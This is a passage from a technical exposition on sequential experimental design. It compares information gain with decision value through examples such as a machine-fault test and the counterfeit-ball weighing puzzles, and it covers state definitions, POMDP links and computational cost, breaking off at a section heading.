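Both counts of weighings assume that the experimenter wants to identify the ball. Often a measurement is only a step towards some other decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, value a measurement by how much it improves that decision. If u(a,X) is the payoff from action a when the truth is X, the *expected value of sample information* is

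E[ max over a of E(u(a,X) | M) ] − max over a of E(u(a,X)).

The first term is the average payoff when the decision-maker sees the outcome M before acting, and the second is the payoff from acting immediately. If the same action is best after every outcome, the difference is zero, however much the decision-maker has learned.

Suppose a machine has one of eight equally likely faults. Four are in the pump and four in the motor, and the owner has time to replace only one of these units. Replacing the right one is worth $100 and replacing the wrong one is worth nothing. One test shows which of four suppliers made the faulty part, but each supplier made one suspect part in the pump and one in the motor. Another test shows whether the fault is in the pump or the motor.

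| Test | Expected gain (bits) | Chance of replacing the right unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 2 | 1/2 | $0 |
| Pump or motor | 1 | 1 | $50 |

An owner who can run only one test and maximises the bits gained will choose the supplier test, and then has to guess which unit to replace. An owner who can run both tests will gain 3 bits, compared with 2 from the supplier test alone and the 1 bit required for the decision.

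Redefining the unknown as "pump or motor" solves this problem, because the supplier test then gains nothing and the other test gains 1 bit. But the test that gains the most bits may not be the most valuable one, even when the unknown is exactly what the decision depends on.

Suppose that replacing a part saves $100 if it is defective and wastes $100 if it is sound, so the owner should replace it only if the chance of a defect is above 50%. Frankel and Kamenica use a problem of this form to show that similar changes in belief can have very different values. Evidence that raises the chance from 49% to 90% is worth $80, because the owner now replaces the part. Evidence that raises it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing, because the owner would have replaced it anyway. The entropy falls by 0.531 bits in both cases.

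Information gain and decision value can also rank two tests in opposite orders. Suppose the part has a 20% chance of being defective. A *clearing test* passes five out of eight sound parts and never passes a defective one. Half the time the part passes, which proves it is sound. Otherwise, the chance of a defect rises to 40%. The test gains 0.236 bits but is worth nothing, because 40% is too low to justify a replacement. A *confirming test* detects one in five defects and never gives a false alarm. It gains only 0.098 bits, but 4% of the time it reveals a defect that the owner would otherwise have left in place, so it is worth $4.

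DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, still aims to reduce uncertainty but chooses the measure of uncertainty to suit the experiment's purpose. Any non-negative function of the current probabilities can serve as the uncertainty, and the information in an experiment is the expected fall in that function. When the experimenter knows the possible actions and their losses, the function should be derived from those losses. For the part, the uncertainty is the average loss from not knowing whether it is defective, which starts at $20. The confirming test reduces this to $16 on average, and the clearing test leaves it at $20.

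The choice of function also matters for nine balls. Suppose an experimenter wins a prize for naming the heavy ball, so that the uncertainty is the chance of naming the wrong one:

| Balls on each pan at first | Expected gain (bits) | Chance of naming the ball after one weighing | Chance after two weighings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 2 | 1.436 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 1/3 | 1 |
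| 4 | 1.392 | 1/3 | 7/9 |

With only one weighing, all four openings give the same chance of winning the prize. With two, three against three is clearly the best opening. A greedy experimenter who looks only at the chance of winning after the first weighing has no reason to choose it, but one who maximises bits does. Maximising bits can therefore be a useful way to choose an early measurement even when the final goal is something else.

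### When no decision is in view

The inquiries Lindley had in mind have no payoffs to put into Raiffa and Schlaifer's formula. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, observes that scientists seldom know clearly how useful their results will be. He argues that maximising information is nevertheless a special case of maximising expected utility. A later commentary with the same title sets out the argument step by step.

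1. The scientist's decision is which probability distribution q to report. The reward depends on the report and on the truth, x.
2. Honesty must pay. The report with the highest expected reward must be the scientist's actual posterior, and no other report may do as well.
3. The reward must be *local*, meaning that it depends on the report only through the probability that the report gave to the truth.
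4. If the reward also varies smoothly with the report, and there are more than two possible answers, it must have the form A log q(x) + B(x), with A positive.
5. The best expected reward after an outcome is therefore −A times the posterior entropy, plus the average of B. That average is the same before and after the experiment once the scientist averages over outcomes, so it cancels. What remains is A times the expected information gain.

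Locality is the assumption most open to dispute, and the commentary concedes that it is harder to motivate than honesty. The *Brier score*, which penalises a report by its squared distance from the truth, also rewards honesty but isn't local. When k candidates are equally likely, the expected penalty for an honest report is 1 − 1/k. With nine balls, the average penalty after the first weighing is 2/3 for all four openings, so a scientist rewarded by the Brier score would again have no preference among them.

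Locality seems reasonable when the possible answers are separate labels, as with the balls, but less so when some wrong answers are better than others. Someone estimating the right dose of a drug would prefer a report that puts most of the probability near the true dose to one that puts it far away, even if both give the true dose itself the same probability. Variance may then be a better measure of uncertainty than entropy, since it is the expected loss when the penalty is squared error.

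Frankel and Kamenica show that entropy and variance have a sound basis in decision theory. A measure of information matches the value of news in some decision problem exactly when it is never negative, is zero for news that doesn't change beliefs, and has the same expected total whichever order the news arrives in. Entropy and variance each correspond to a measure of this kind. Neither is right for every decision, so the case for measuring information in bits is strongest when the experimenter can't say what the results will be used for.

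### Comparisons that hold for every purpose

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as good as another for every prior and every decision exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first. This means that someone could reproduce the second experiment's outcomes by randomly scrambling the first's, without knowing the truth. The faulty balance is a garbling of the accurate one, since someone could imitate it by randomly misreporting one in ten of the accurate balance's readings.

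A planner can use this result to shorten the list of measurements before solving the recurrence. If a measurement is a garbling of another that costs no more and leaves the same options open, the planner can drop it whatever the objective. (The errors must also be independent of those in later measurements.)

Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of measurements unranked. The owner of the machine can't use it to choose between the supplier test and the pump-or-motor test, because each is better for some decision. It also doesn't rank three against three above four against four for the nine balls. An accurate weighing sorts the balls into three groups, and its result determines the result of another weighing only if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. If both have three groups, the groups must be identical. Someone who only wants to know whether ball 9 is heavy, for example,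 does better to weigh the other eight, four against four.

Expected information gain can rank any two experiments, but only for a given prior. In *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, Feldman considers ranking one experiment above another only if it leaves no more uncertainty, by a single chosen measure, under every prior. This ordering is also only partial. In the machine example, the supplier test gives more information if the owner already knows the fault is in the pump, but the pump-or-motor test gives more if the owner already knows the supplier.

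### Costs, and when to stop

Once the decision has a payoff, the planner can also compare a measurement's benefit with what must be given up to make it. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference the *net gain of sampling*. Both amounts must be on the same scale, and Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest patients cured or hours spent on research as alternatives to money.

Let S(x) be the expected payoff from the best action in state x, where the state includes the current probabilities, and let c(u) be the price of measurement u. The choice that Blackwell and colleagues described in 1949, between acting now and taking another observation, becomes

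J_k(x) = max { S(x), max over u of ( E[ J_{k+1}(f(x,u,m)) ] − c(u) ) }, with J_N(x) = S(x).

In the earlier example, the part has a 20% chance of being defective. If each test costs $5 and the owner can run at most two, neither test is worth its price on its own, because the clearing test alone is worth nothing and the confirming test alone is worth $4. A greedy owner therefore leaves the part in place without testing it.

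A planner who works backward finds a better plan. If a first clearing test fails to pass the part, the chance of a defect is 40%. A second clearing test with independent errors then has a 0.625 probability of failing to pass it too. If that happens, the chance of a defect rises to 64%, and replacing the part is worth $64 − $36 = $28 on average. The second test is worth (0.625 × $28) − $5 = $12.50 after its cost. The first test fails to pass the part half the time, so starting is worth (0.5 × $12.50) − $5 = $1.25. The gain is small, but planning can matter even more for decisions than for information, because several measurements may together change a choice that none of them could change alone.

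Raiffa and Schlaifer define the *expected value of perfect information* as the average improvement from learning the truth before acting. This value is $20 for the part. No series of tests can be worth more, so the owner should stop testing as soon as this value falls below the price of the cheapest test.

An experimenter who counts in bits can include costs too, but has to decide how many bits a measurement must gain to be worth taking. Suppose each weighing of the five balls costs the equivalent of c bits:

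- If c is below 1.333, the best opening is one against one, and the experimenter continues until the ball is found.
- If c is between 1.333 and 1.522, the best plan is to weigh two against two once and then stop.
- If c is above 1.522, the experimenter shouldn't weigh at all.

Even a very small penalty per weighing breaks the tie between the two plans in favour of the one with fewer weighings on average. The greedy opening is best only when the penalty is so large that the experimenter will weigh just once.

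In some experiments, changing the measurement settings takes longer than measuring. Han, Karvanen and Parviainen (2024), in *Dynamic programming principle in cost-efficient sequential design*, study Josephson junctions, components of quantum computers that experimenters test close to absolute zero. The experimenter sends current pulses through a junction and records whether each produces a voltage. The best pulse heights depend on the properties being estimated, so it helps to adjust the heights as the estimates improve. But an adjustment takes much longer than a measurement, and the temperature stays stable for only a short time.

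Han and colleagues measure accuracy by a quantity D, which grows as the estimates become more precise. In their model, a pair of measurements adds about 0.04 to D when D is 0.5, but about 0.51 when D is 5, because better estimates allow better settings. If an adjustment takes time C and the experimenter then measures until a total time s has passed, D rises to D′ = D + (s − C)h(D), where h(D) is the gain per unit of measuring time. They solve two problems:

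- **Most accuracy in a fixed time:** u(D,t) = max over s of { D′ − D + u(D′, t + s) }, with u = 0 when too little time remains for another adjustment.
- **Least time to a required accuracy:** v(D) = min over s of { s + v(D′) }, with v = 0 once D reaches the target.

When the total time is fixed, the planner must track how much time is left, because a late adjustment may not gain enough to justify the time it takes. When the target accuracy is fixed, the planner needs to track only the accuracy reached so far. The best times to adjust differ between the two problems, so an experimenter has to choose the objective before planning the schedule.

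### Planning directly for the final decision

Raiffa and Schlaifer's approach can be hard to use when there are many possible outcomes, because the planner must find the best action after each one. In *ACTION-BED*, Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) avoid finding these actions separately by training two neural networks together on simulated experiments. One network chooses each measurement, and the other chooses the final action from the full record of results. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average loss from the final action, without needing the posterior.

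They also prove a general version of DeGroot's point, that minimising the expected loss from a decision is equivalent to minimising some measure of expected uncertainty, and that each suitable measure of uncertainty corresponds to at least one loss. Maximising information corresponds to the logarithmic loss in Bernardo's argument. The method's main advantage is therefore that specifying a loss and training for it is often easier than estimating the matching uncertainty.

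Their experiments show how much the objective can matter. In one simulation, the networks apply forces to a pendulum to estimate its physical properties. Training on a loss that gave some properties more weight, instead of on the ordinary squared error, reduced the weighted error from 0.0049 to 0.0035 but raised the ordinary error from 0.0060 to 0.0098. With a double pendulum, the rival method DAD, which trains its measurement network to maximise information, appeared to gain slightly more information than ACTION-BED but had almost twice the squared error.

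A test with handwritten digits resembles the example of the machine with the irrelevant supplier. The experimenter sees five small patches of an image and has to name the digit. Choosing patches for their information about the whole image gave 81.8% accuracy, choosing them for their information about the digit gave 95.1%, and ACTION-BED reached 97.4%. Most of the improvement came from seeking information about the digit instead of the whole image. The last 2.3 points probably come from easier training, because the loss that ACTION-BED used here has the same ideal policy as maximising information about the digit.

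ACTION-BED didn't win every comparison. ALINE, an information-based method, located two hidden signal sources with a squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0055 for ACTION-BED, though ALINE used about 2.5 times as much computing time. When Rossa and colleagues instead trained ACTION-BED on a loss that gave more weight to reducing small errors, it gained more information than ALINE, even though it wasn't trained to maximise information. A loss that suits the task may therefore be harder to train on than a substitute, so the best loss for training need not be the one used to judge the result.

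## What the state has to record

Backward induction calculates one value for each state, so a planner must decide what a state contains. The full *history*, meaning every measurement so far and its outcome, would always be enough. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls this the complete information state. But the number of possible histories grows quickly, and most of them contain details that no longer matter. For example, an experimenter who has narrowed nine balls down to three doesn't need to remember which weighings ruled out the other six.

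### A test for a state

Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, defines the state as everything necessary and sufficient to work out the rewards, the constraints on the next choice, and how the state will change. This gives a practical test. Two histories may share a state only if the following are the same after both:

- the measurements that are feasible next;
- the probability of each outcome of each of those measurements;
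- the rewards for those measurements and outcomes.

If two histories share a state, adding the same measurement and outcome to each must give longer histories that also share a state.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024) formalize the test in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. Once the planner knows the state and the next action, the rest of the history must not change the expected reward or the probabilities of the next state. If both conditions hold, dynamic programming over these states finds a policy as good as any that uses the full history. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) notes that the usual argument by backward induction applies without change.

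A record of only the last few measurements is generally not an adequate state. Suppose one of nine balls is heavy, and the experimenter remembers only that balls 1 and 2 have just balanced. If that was the first weighing, seven candidates remain. If an earlier weighing had narrowed the candidates to balls 1, 2 and 3, the heavy ball must be ball 3. Sinha and Mahajan also show that choosing partly at random can beat every fixed rule when the state is inadequate, although it never helps when the experimenter remembers every measurement.

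### When a count of candidates is enough

In the heavy-ball problem, the state needs to record only how many balls could still be the heavy one, not which ones, as long as these candidates are equally likely and cleared balls stay off the balance.

Loxley and Cheung state the condition that every ball is equally likely to be the heavy one. Without it, the number of remaining candidates doesn't determine how much information the next weighing is expected to give. Suppose again that an experimenter is 90% sure the heavy ball is ball 1 and thinks the other eight are equally likely. They weigh balls 1 to 3 against balls 4 to 6. Whichever pan sinks, three candidates remain, and one more weighing will identify the heavy ball. If the right pan sinks, balls 4 to 6 are equally likely, and that weighing is expected to give 1.585 bits. If the left pan sinks, ball 1 has a probability of 97.3%, and the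 weighing is expected to give only 0.206 bits.

A count also isn't enough to choose which candidates to weigh. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and one weighing is left. Comparing the two likely balls gains 1.522 bits, while comparing the two unlikely ones gains 0.922 bits.

It is enough to record which balls are still candidates, because an accurate weighing rules balls out but leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Balls with equal prior probabilities are still interchangeable, so for the experimenter who suspects ball 1, the state needs to include only whether ball 1 is still a candidate and how many of the other eight are.

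### A known-good ball

Even when all candidates are equally likely, the number of candidates left may not show whether any balls have been cleared by earlier weighings. This information is useful because a cleared ball can go back on the balance to make the number of balls on each side equal.

This matters when the experimenter wants the fewest weighings on average. Six candidates then need more weighings than seven (an average of 2 against 13/7), because weighing all but one of the six would put five on the pans, and five balls don't divide equally. Adding a seventh ball allows three on each pan with one left out, even though the added ball might be the heavy one.

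A known-good ball also helps with six candidates. Sniedovich puts three candidates on one pan, and two candidates and the known-good ball on the other. The pans balance one time in six, in which case the candidate left on the table is the heavy ball. Otherwise two or three candidates remain, and one more weighing finds the heavy ball. The average is 1 + 5/6 = 11/6, or about 1.833 weighings.

So six candidates at the start are in a different state from six candidates left over from a larger set. With twelve balls, a good opening is three against three. Half the time a pan sinks, leaving three candidates and one more weighing. Otherwise six candidates remain, along with six balls that the experimenter now knows to be good. The true average is therefore

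1 + (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 11/6) = 29/12, or 2.417.

A recurrence that records only the number of candidates would use 2 instead of 11/6 and give 2.5. Sniedovich notes that Bellman and Gluss also left out the option of using a known-good ball when they minimised the average. The correction adds little to the state. After any first weighing on an accurate balance, at least one ball is known to be good, so the state needs to record only the number of candidates and whether a known-good ball is available.

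An experimenter who maximises total bits can ignore the difference, because splitting the candidates as evenly as possible into three groups is always optimal for that purpose and never requires an extra ball. So although any state that passes the test is safe, a state that fails it may still give the right answer for a particular objective.

### When the odd ball may be heavy or light

In the textbook version of the puzzle, the odd ball may be heavier or lighter than the rest, and the experimenter must find out which. Each ball starts with two possibilities, so twelve balls give 24 possible answers.

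A count of candidates no longer works, because a ball that has been on a sinking pan differs from one that has been on a rising pan. The first can only be heavy or good, and the second can only be light or good. Khovanova proves that every ball that has been on the balance is either known to be good or suspected in only one direction. The state therefore consists of four counts: untested, possibly heavy, possibly light, and known good. A ball's status changes as follows:

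| Status before | On the pan that sinks | On the pan that rises | On the table when a pan sinks | On a pan when they balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Possibly heavy | Possibly light | Good | Good |
| Possibly heavy | Possibly heavy | Good | Good | Good |
| Possibly light | Good | Possibly light | Good | Good |

Balls on the table keep their status when the pans balance, and good balls stay good.

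Andreica and Ţăpuş (2013), in *Efficient Online Algorithmic Strategies for Several Two-Player Games*, use these counts to solve the puzzle by dynamic programming. They observe that untested balls never occur together with possibly heavy or possibly light ones, because the first time a pan sinks, every ball still on the table is known to be good. For twelve balls, this leaves at most 102 combinations of counts, compared with more than 500,000 states if each ball were tracked separately.

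### Twelve balls in three weighings

Three weighings have 27 possible series of readings, only three more than the 24 possible answers. The first weighing must put four balls against four, which leaves eight possible answers whatever the reading. Denker (2004) explains in *The Twelve-Coins Puzzle* why three against three fails: if the pans balance, six untested balls remain, with twelve possible answers, and two weighings can distinguish only nine. Five against five also fails, because ten possible answers remain if a pan sinks.

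Suppose balls 1 to 4 are on the left and balls 5 to 8 on the right. If the pans balance, balls 9 to 12 are untested and the rest are good. The experimenter weighs 9, 10 and 11 against three good balls:

- If 9, 10 and 11 sink, one of them is heavy, and weighing 9 against 10 shows which.
- If they rise, one of them is light, and the same weighing settles it.
- If the pans balance, ball 12 is the odd one, and weighing it against a good ball shows whether it is heavy or light.

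If the left pan sinks in the first weighing, balls 1 to 4 are possibly heavy and balls 5 to 8 possibly light. The experimenter weighs 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6:

- If the left pan sinks, either 1 or 2 is heavy or 6 is light. Weighing 1 against 2 distinguishes the three cases.
- If the right pan sinks, either 3 or 4 is heavy or 5 is light, and weighing 3 against 4 settles it.
- If the pans balance, 7 or 8 is light, and weighing them against each other shows which.

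If the right pan sinks first, the same plan works with the two sides exchanged.

The known-good balls are essential. After a balanced first weighing, the experimenter can use them to resolve the four untested balls in two more weighings. Someone who starts with only four balls, none known to be good, needs three weighings.

### Why thirteen balls are too many

Without a known-good ball, no plan can be sure of finding the odd ball among thirteen and telling whether it is heavy or light in three weighings. This is true even though there are only 26 possible answers and three weighings have 27 possible outcomes.

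Suppose the experimenter starts by weighing m balls against m. If the left pan sinks, either one of the m balls on the left is heavy or one of the m on the right is light, so there are 2m possible answers. There are also 2m if the right pan sinks. If the pans balance, 13 − 2m balls are untested, with two possible answers each. The two remaining weighings can distinguish at most nine answers, and all three counts are even, so for the plan to work each reading can leave at most eight. The three readings can therefore cover at most 24 answers, two fewer than the 26 possible.

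With a known-good ball, the experimenter can weigh an odd number of untested balls. The experimenter weighs five of them against four and the known-good one. If either pan sinks, nine possible answers remain, and if the pans balance, the four balls left off the scale leave eight. The three outcomes account for all 26 possible answers, and two more weighings are enough after any of them.

Halbeisen and Hungerbühler (1995), in *The general counterfeit coin problem*, use the same kind of argument to prove that the limit for w weighings is (3^w − 3)/2 balls when there may be no odd ball. They calculate that 48 weighings could find one odd grain among all the sand on the beach of Sicily.

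The limit also depends on what the experimenter has to find out. Nguyen (2015), in *Optimal non-adaptive solutions for the counterfeit coin problem*, gives the limits for every version of the puzzle. For three weighings, when there is certainly an odd ball of unknown direction, they are:

| Task | No known-good ball | One known-good ball |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ball and say whether it is heavy or light | 12 | 13 |
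| Find the ball only | 13 | 14 |

An experimenter who only has to find the odd ball can add a thirteenth ball to the twelve-ball plan and never weigh it. If all three weighings balance, the thirteenth ball is the odd one. The same four counts still describe the situation, but the search can now end when the only remaining candidate is an untested ball. An experimenter who also had to say whether that ball was heavy or light would need one more weighing.

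The best plan for thirteen balls leaves two answers undistinguished. The correct answer is one of those two with probability 2/26, so the plan gains nearly all the information, 4.623 of the 4.700 bits.

### When the readings contain errors

All these counts work only if the balance rules out balls with certainty. Suppose one ball in nine is heavy, and an experimenter weighs three against three on the faulty balance, which misreports one reading in ten. If the left pan sinks, each ball on the left has a probability of 0.3 of being the heavy one, and each of the other six has a probability of 0.017. All nine are still candidates, so the count has not changed even though the experimenter has learned a great deal.

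The state now has to be the whole posterior. This is sufficient because the posterior determines the chances of every outcome of every weighing, and Bayes' rule can update it without any other record of the past. The planner can still merge histories that lead to the same posterior. If the experimenter repeats the weighing and gets "left" and then "right", the posterior is the same as for "right" and then "left", with a probability of 0.162 for each ball on a pan and 0.009 for each ball on the table.

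This assumes that the errors are independent. If the balance repeats the same error every time the same balls go on it, the experimenter learns nothing by repeating a weighing. In that case the state must also include beliefs about the errors, because the probabilities of the balls alone don't show which weighings would be repeats.

A posterior over nine balls is a list of nine numbers. If the unknown is continuous, the posterior is a curve, which in general no finite list can describe exactly. Huan and Marzouk list several ways to store it. If every posterior belongs to one family of distributions, the planner can store just its parameters. Otherwise it can record the curve's height at a grid of points, or keep the prior and the full history. In Powell's example of the first case, an engineer uses a noisy simulator to compare designs for an electric car. If the beliefs about the designs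 are independent and normally distributed, the state is one mean and one variance for each design.

### The link to partially observable decisions

Control theorists call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The decision-maker acts on a system whose condition is hidden and receives only signals about it. Sinha and Mahajan describe the standard solution, which treats the posterior over the hidden condition, called the *belief state*, as if it were a visible state. In most measurement problems, the experimenter's beliefs change but the hidden condition, such as whether a ball is heavy, does not.

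Powell considers a player's beliefs part of the state in bandit problems, where the player learns by trying machines with unknown payoffs. He objects to a 2019 tutorial by Lazaric which states that these problems have no state variable.

Researchers have developed many algorithms for POMDPs since Smallwood and Sondik's, but most don't suit a planner whose reward is information, measured in bits. In a standard POMDP, the reward depends on the hidden condition and the action. The expected reward is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by the posterior probabilities, so it is *linear* in the posterior. The value function therefore consists of flat pieces joined at the edges, which an algorithm can store exactly as a list.

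Entropy is a curved function of the probabilities. With two suspects, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and zero when either is certain, whereas a linear function that is zero at both ends is also zero in the middle. A linear score of the final posterior couldn't replace entropy. The average of the possible posteriors always equals the prior, so a linear score would have the same expected value after every measurement and couldn't be used to rank them. Huan and Marzouk cite a general result showing that a reward can't be linear in the belief state if it ranks experiments by how informative they are. They conclude that algorithms built for piecewise linear functions are generally unsuitable for their problem.

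A planner who has to make a decision often avoids this difficulty. If the machine part that may need replacing has probability p of being defective, the best action is worth the larger of zero and 200p − 100 dollars. Plotted against p, this payoff is two straight lines that meet at p = 0.5. Standard POMDP algorithms can handle such a payoff, however many tests come before it.

Loxley and Cheung avoid the problem by excluding noisy measurements, which they say makes their algorithm tractable. When the instrument is accurate and the prior is uniform, the posterior is always uniform over the remaining candidates, so a single number is enough to describe it.

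### Position, settings and budget

Two experimenters with the same beliefs may be able to make different measurements. Huan and Marzouk therefore add a *physical state* to the belief state, such as the location of a movable sensor. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a *constraint state* for anything that limits the next choice. Its recurrence gives the best value for each combination of history and constraint state.

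In the submarine search, the state has to include the ship's position. On a large grid, it must also include which squares the sonar has already covered, because ten unsearched squares next to the ship are worth more than ten in a far corner.

**Previous setting.** Some instruments can change only gradually. If each new setting must be within a distance δ of the last one, the planner has to record the last one. Guo and colleagues tested such a limit in a search for hidden sources, restricting each move to 0.1. A policy trained without the limit explored inefficiently when they imposed it, and left a lot of uncertainty about the sources' locations.

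**Remaining budget.** When measurements have different prices, the number already taken doesn't determine how many more the experimenter can afford. The state must then include the money left, which falls by the price of each measurement. When a first clearing test doesn't pass the machine part, a second is well worth its $5 price. If two owners have the same beliefs about the part but one has $5 left and the other has $4, only the first can run the second test.

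Observing a cost can also change the beliefs. If a laboratory charges more for contaminated samples, its bill is evidence about whether the sample is contaminated. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* includes past costs in the history for this reason.

### Measuring a quantity that varies over space

Suppose a robot measures the salinity of a lake at a series of points. Readings from nearby points tend to be similar, so each one also provides information about its surroundings. A common model for this is a *Gaussian process*, in which the readings at any set of points have a joint normal distribution and their correlations depend on the points' locations.

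Loxley and Cheung first write the recurrence with only the robot's current position as the state, then correct it. The uncertainty about the next reading depends on everywhere the robot has been. Before the robot measures at a new location, the variance there is

σ² = κ − **p**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**p**.

Here κ is the variance at that location before any measurements, **p** lists its covariances with the locations already visited, and the matrix **C** contains the variances and covariances of the earlier readings, including their noise. As in the earlier Gaussian examples, the readings themselves don't appear in the formula, so the state has to hold every location visited but none of the outcomes. The corrected recurrence is

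J_k(x₀, …, x_k) = H(M_k | x₀, …, x_k) + max over moves of J_{k+1}(x₀, …, x_{k+1}),

where x_k is the robot's location at stage k. The readings contain noise, but the outcome's entropy is still a safe guide when the noise is the same everywhere, because it then adds the same amount to every choice.

The state has to record more than the robot's current position. Suppose the salinity along a shore has a variance of 1 at every point, the correlation between two points halves with each kilometre between them, and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.1. The robot has taken two readings, the second at its current position, the 1 km mark. A third reading at 2 km gains 1.56 bits about the salinity if the first was at 0 km, but only 0.46 bits if the first was also at 2 km.

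The order of the visits doesn't affect the variance, so two routes that cover the same locations and end at the same place can share a state. The outcomes matter again if the robot has to learn how quickly the correlation fades.

Adding missing information to the state is called *state augmentation*, and here it makes the state longer with every measurement. But Loxley and Cheung suggest that a new reading may depend appreciably on only some of the earlier locations. If so, the robot can leave the others out of the calculation with little loss.

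## How the work grows with the number of choices

Every detail added to the state makes planning more expensive, because backward induction has to solve the recurrence for each possible state. At each stage, Loxley and Cheung's algorithm goes through the states one by one, tries every feasible measurement, and averages over the outcomes. With N stages, S states at each stage, C feasible measurements in each state and O possible outcomes of each measurement, the number of terms to calculate is

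work = N × S × C × O.

Each term is the probability of an outcome times the sum of its information and a value already in the table. If the numbers of choices and outcomes vary from state to state, the planner adds up the actual counts, and using the largest values in the formula gives an upper limit. The formula also assumes that each term takes about the same effort to calculate, but with a noisy instrument a term can be slow because the planner has to work out a new posterior.

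Doubling either the number of choices or the number of stages doubles the work if nothing else changes. But adding choices can also add states. For example, if an instrument's next setting must be close to its last one, the state has to include the last setting. Making the settings twice as finely spaced then doubles both the number of states and the number of settings within reach, so the work grows fourfold.

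### Counting balls and labelling them

In the heavy-ball problem, a planner who tracks only the number of candidates needs very little computation. With x candidates, each pan can hold from 1 to x/2 balls, rounded down. Adding up these choices for every x from 2 to 27 gives 182 combinations of state and choice. Each has at most three outcomes, so a stage requires at most 546 terms and three weighings at most 1,638. For up to 54 balls there are 729 combinations, about four times as many, because the number of states and the average number of choices per state both roughly double.

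Now suppose the planner labels the balls and records which ones are still candidates. There are 2^27, or about 134 million, possible sets of candidates. Each ball can go on the left pan, on the right pan or on the table, so there are up to 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, ways to place them. Requiring the same number of balls on each pan still leaves about 0.7 trillion.

A table that tracks each ball separately has about 4^27, or 18 quadrillion, combinations of state and choice before requiring the pans to hold equal numbers of balls. This is true even if the planner weighs only candidates, since each ball is either cleared or is a candidate in one of three places (the left pan, the right pan or off the scale). A table that records only the number of candidates and the number placed in each pan has 182 combinations. Both tables give the same best total, because it makes no difference which balls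 are candidates when all of them are equally likely to be heavy.

### The tree of histories

A planner who can't find a compact state can use the full history of choices and outcomes instead. The possible histories form a tree that branches at each stage, first by choice and then by outcome. With ten choices, three outcomes per choice and five stages, the tree has (10 × 3)⁵, or 24.3 million, complete paths.

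The next table compares this tree with a table of values that has 1,000 states at every stage:

| Problem | Terms in the table | Paths in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 choices, 3 outcomes, 5 stages | 150,000 | 24.3 million |
| 20 choices | 300,000 | 777.6 million |
| 6 outcomes | 300,000 | 777.6 million |
| 10 stages | 300,000 | 590 trillion |

Doubling the number of choices at each of the five stages multiplies the number of paths by 2⁵ = 32. Doubling the number of stages increases it far more, because each extra stage multiplies the number of paths by 30.

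Backward induction is still useful on a tree. A policy for this problem must specify a measurement for each series of outcomes that might occur before the last stage, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 decisions. With ten options for each decision, there are 10^121 policies. Backward induction finds the best one without comparing them all, because it settles each decision separately once the later ones are known. Even if the computation takes a long time, the experimenter needs only the 121 entries of the finished policy.

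For a short horizon, the tree can take less computation than the table. With two stages, the tree has only 900 paths, while the table requires 60,000 terms, most of them for states that the experimenter will never reach. A planner can combine the two by working through the tree from the actual starting state and storing each state's value when it first comes up. If another history leads to the same state with the same number of measurements left, the planner looks up the stored value.

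### What makes a problem smaller

Symmetry reduced the labelled balls to a count. In other problems, the main saving comes from ignoring the order of the measurements. Martinelli and Eidsvik (2012), in *Dynamic exploration designs for graphical models using clustering*, plan the exploration of oil prospects. Each well shows whether a prospect contains oil and also changes the odds at related prospects. Their worked example has eight prospects, and drilling them all allows 8! × 2⁸, or about 10.3 million, combinations of order and results. But the order doesn't affect the posterior, so it is enough to track whether each prospect is undrilled, dry or a find, which takes 3⁸ = 6,561 states.

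The number of states still triples with each new prospect. Martinelli and Eidsvik solve the eight-prospect case exactly and suggest using approximations beyond about ten. A faster computer would raise that limit only a little, since twenty prospects have 3.5 billion states. For larger problems, they divide the prospects into clusters, solve each cluster exactly and combine the results. Three clusters of eight have fewer than 20,000 states in total, compared with 282 billion for 24 prospects treated as a single problem. The clusters also provide an upper bound on what the best plan could achieve, and therefore on how much the approximation could lose.

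Sometimes the available measurements can lead to only a small fraction of the possible states. Suppose someone has to find a number from 1 to 1,000 by asking whether it is below some threshold. If some numbers are more likely than others, the planner has to track which candidates remain, not just how many, but they always form an unbroken range. There are 500,500 such ranges, compared with 2^1000 possible sets of numbers. Trying every useful threshold in every range means checking about 167 million combinations per stage, which a computer can manage.

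Restrictions on movement can help in the same way. Loxley and Cheung point out that the ship's position limits which measurement states are possible. On their 3 by 3 grid, 9 positions and 512 sets of searched squares give 4,608 combinations. But the ship always stays on squares of one colour, so it can reach at most 112 of them.

A planner can also discard choices without working out all their consequences. Suppose one plan is known to gain a total of T bits. Another measurement can't be the best choice if its immediate gain plus the most that the remaining measurements could add is less than T.

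With ten balls and two weighings, for example, starting with three balls against three gains 3.122 bits in total. A second weighing can never add more than log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the other openings have these upper limits:

| Balls on each pan at first | First gain (bits) | Upper limit on the total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.922 | 2.507 |
| 2 | 1.371 | 2.956 |
| 4 | 1.522 | 3.107 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 2.585 |

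All four limits are below 3.122, so the planner can reject these openings without examining any second weighings. With nine balls the search can end even sooner, because a plan that opens with three against three removes all 3.170 bits of the initial uncertainty, and no plan can gain more.

These bounds never remove the best plan, but the work they save depends on the problem. If many plans have nearly equal totals, the planner may have to examine most of them.

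### Continuous settings and outcomes

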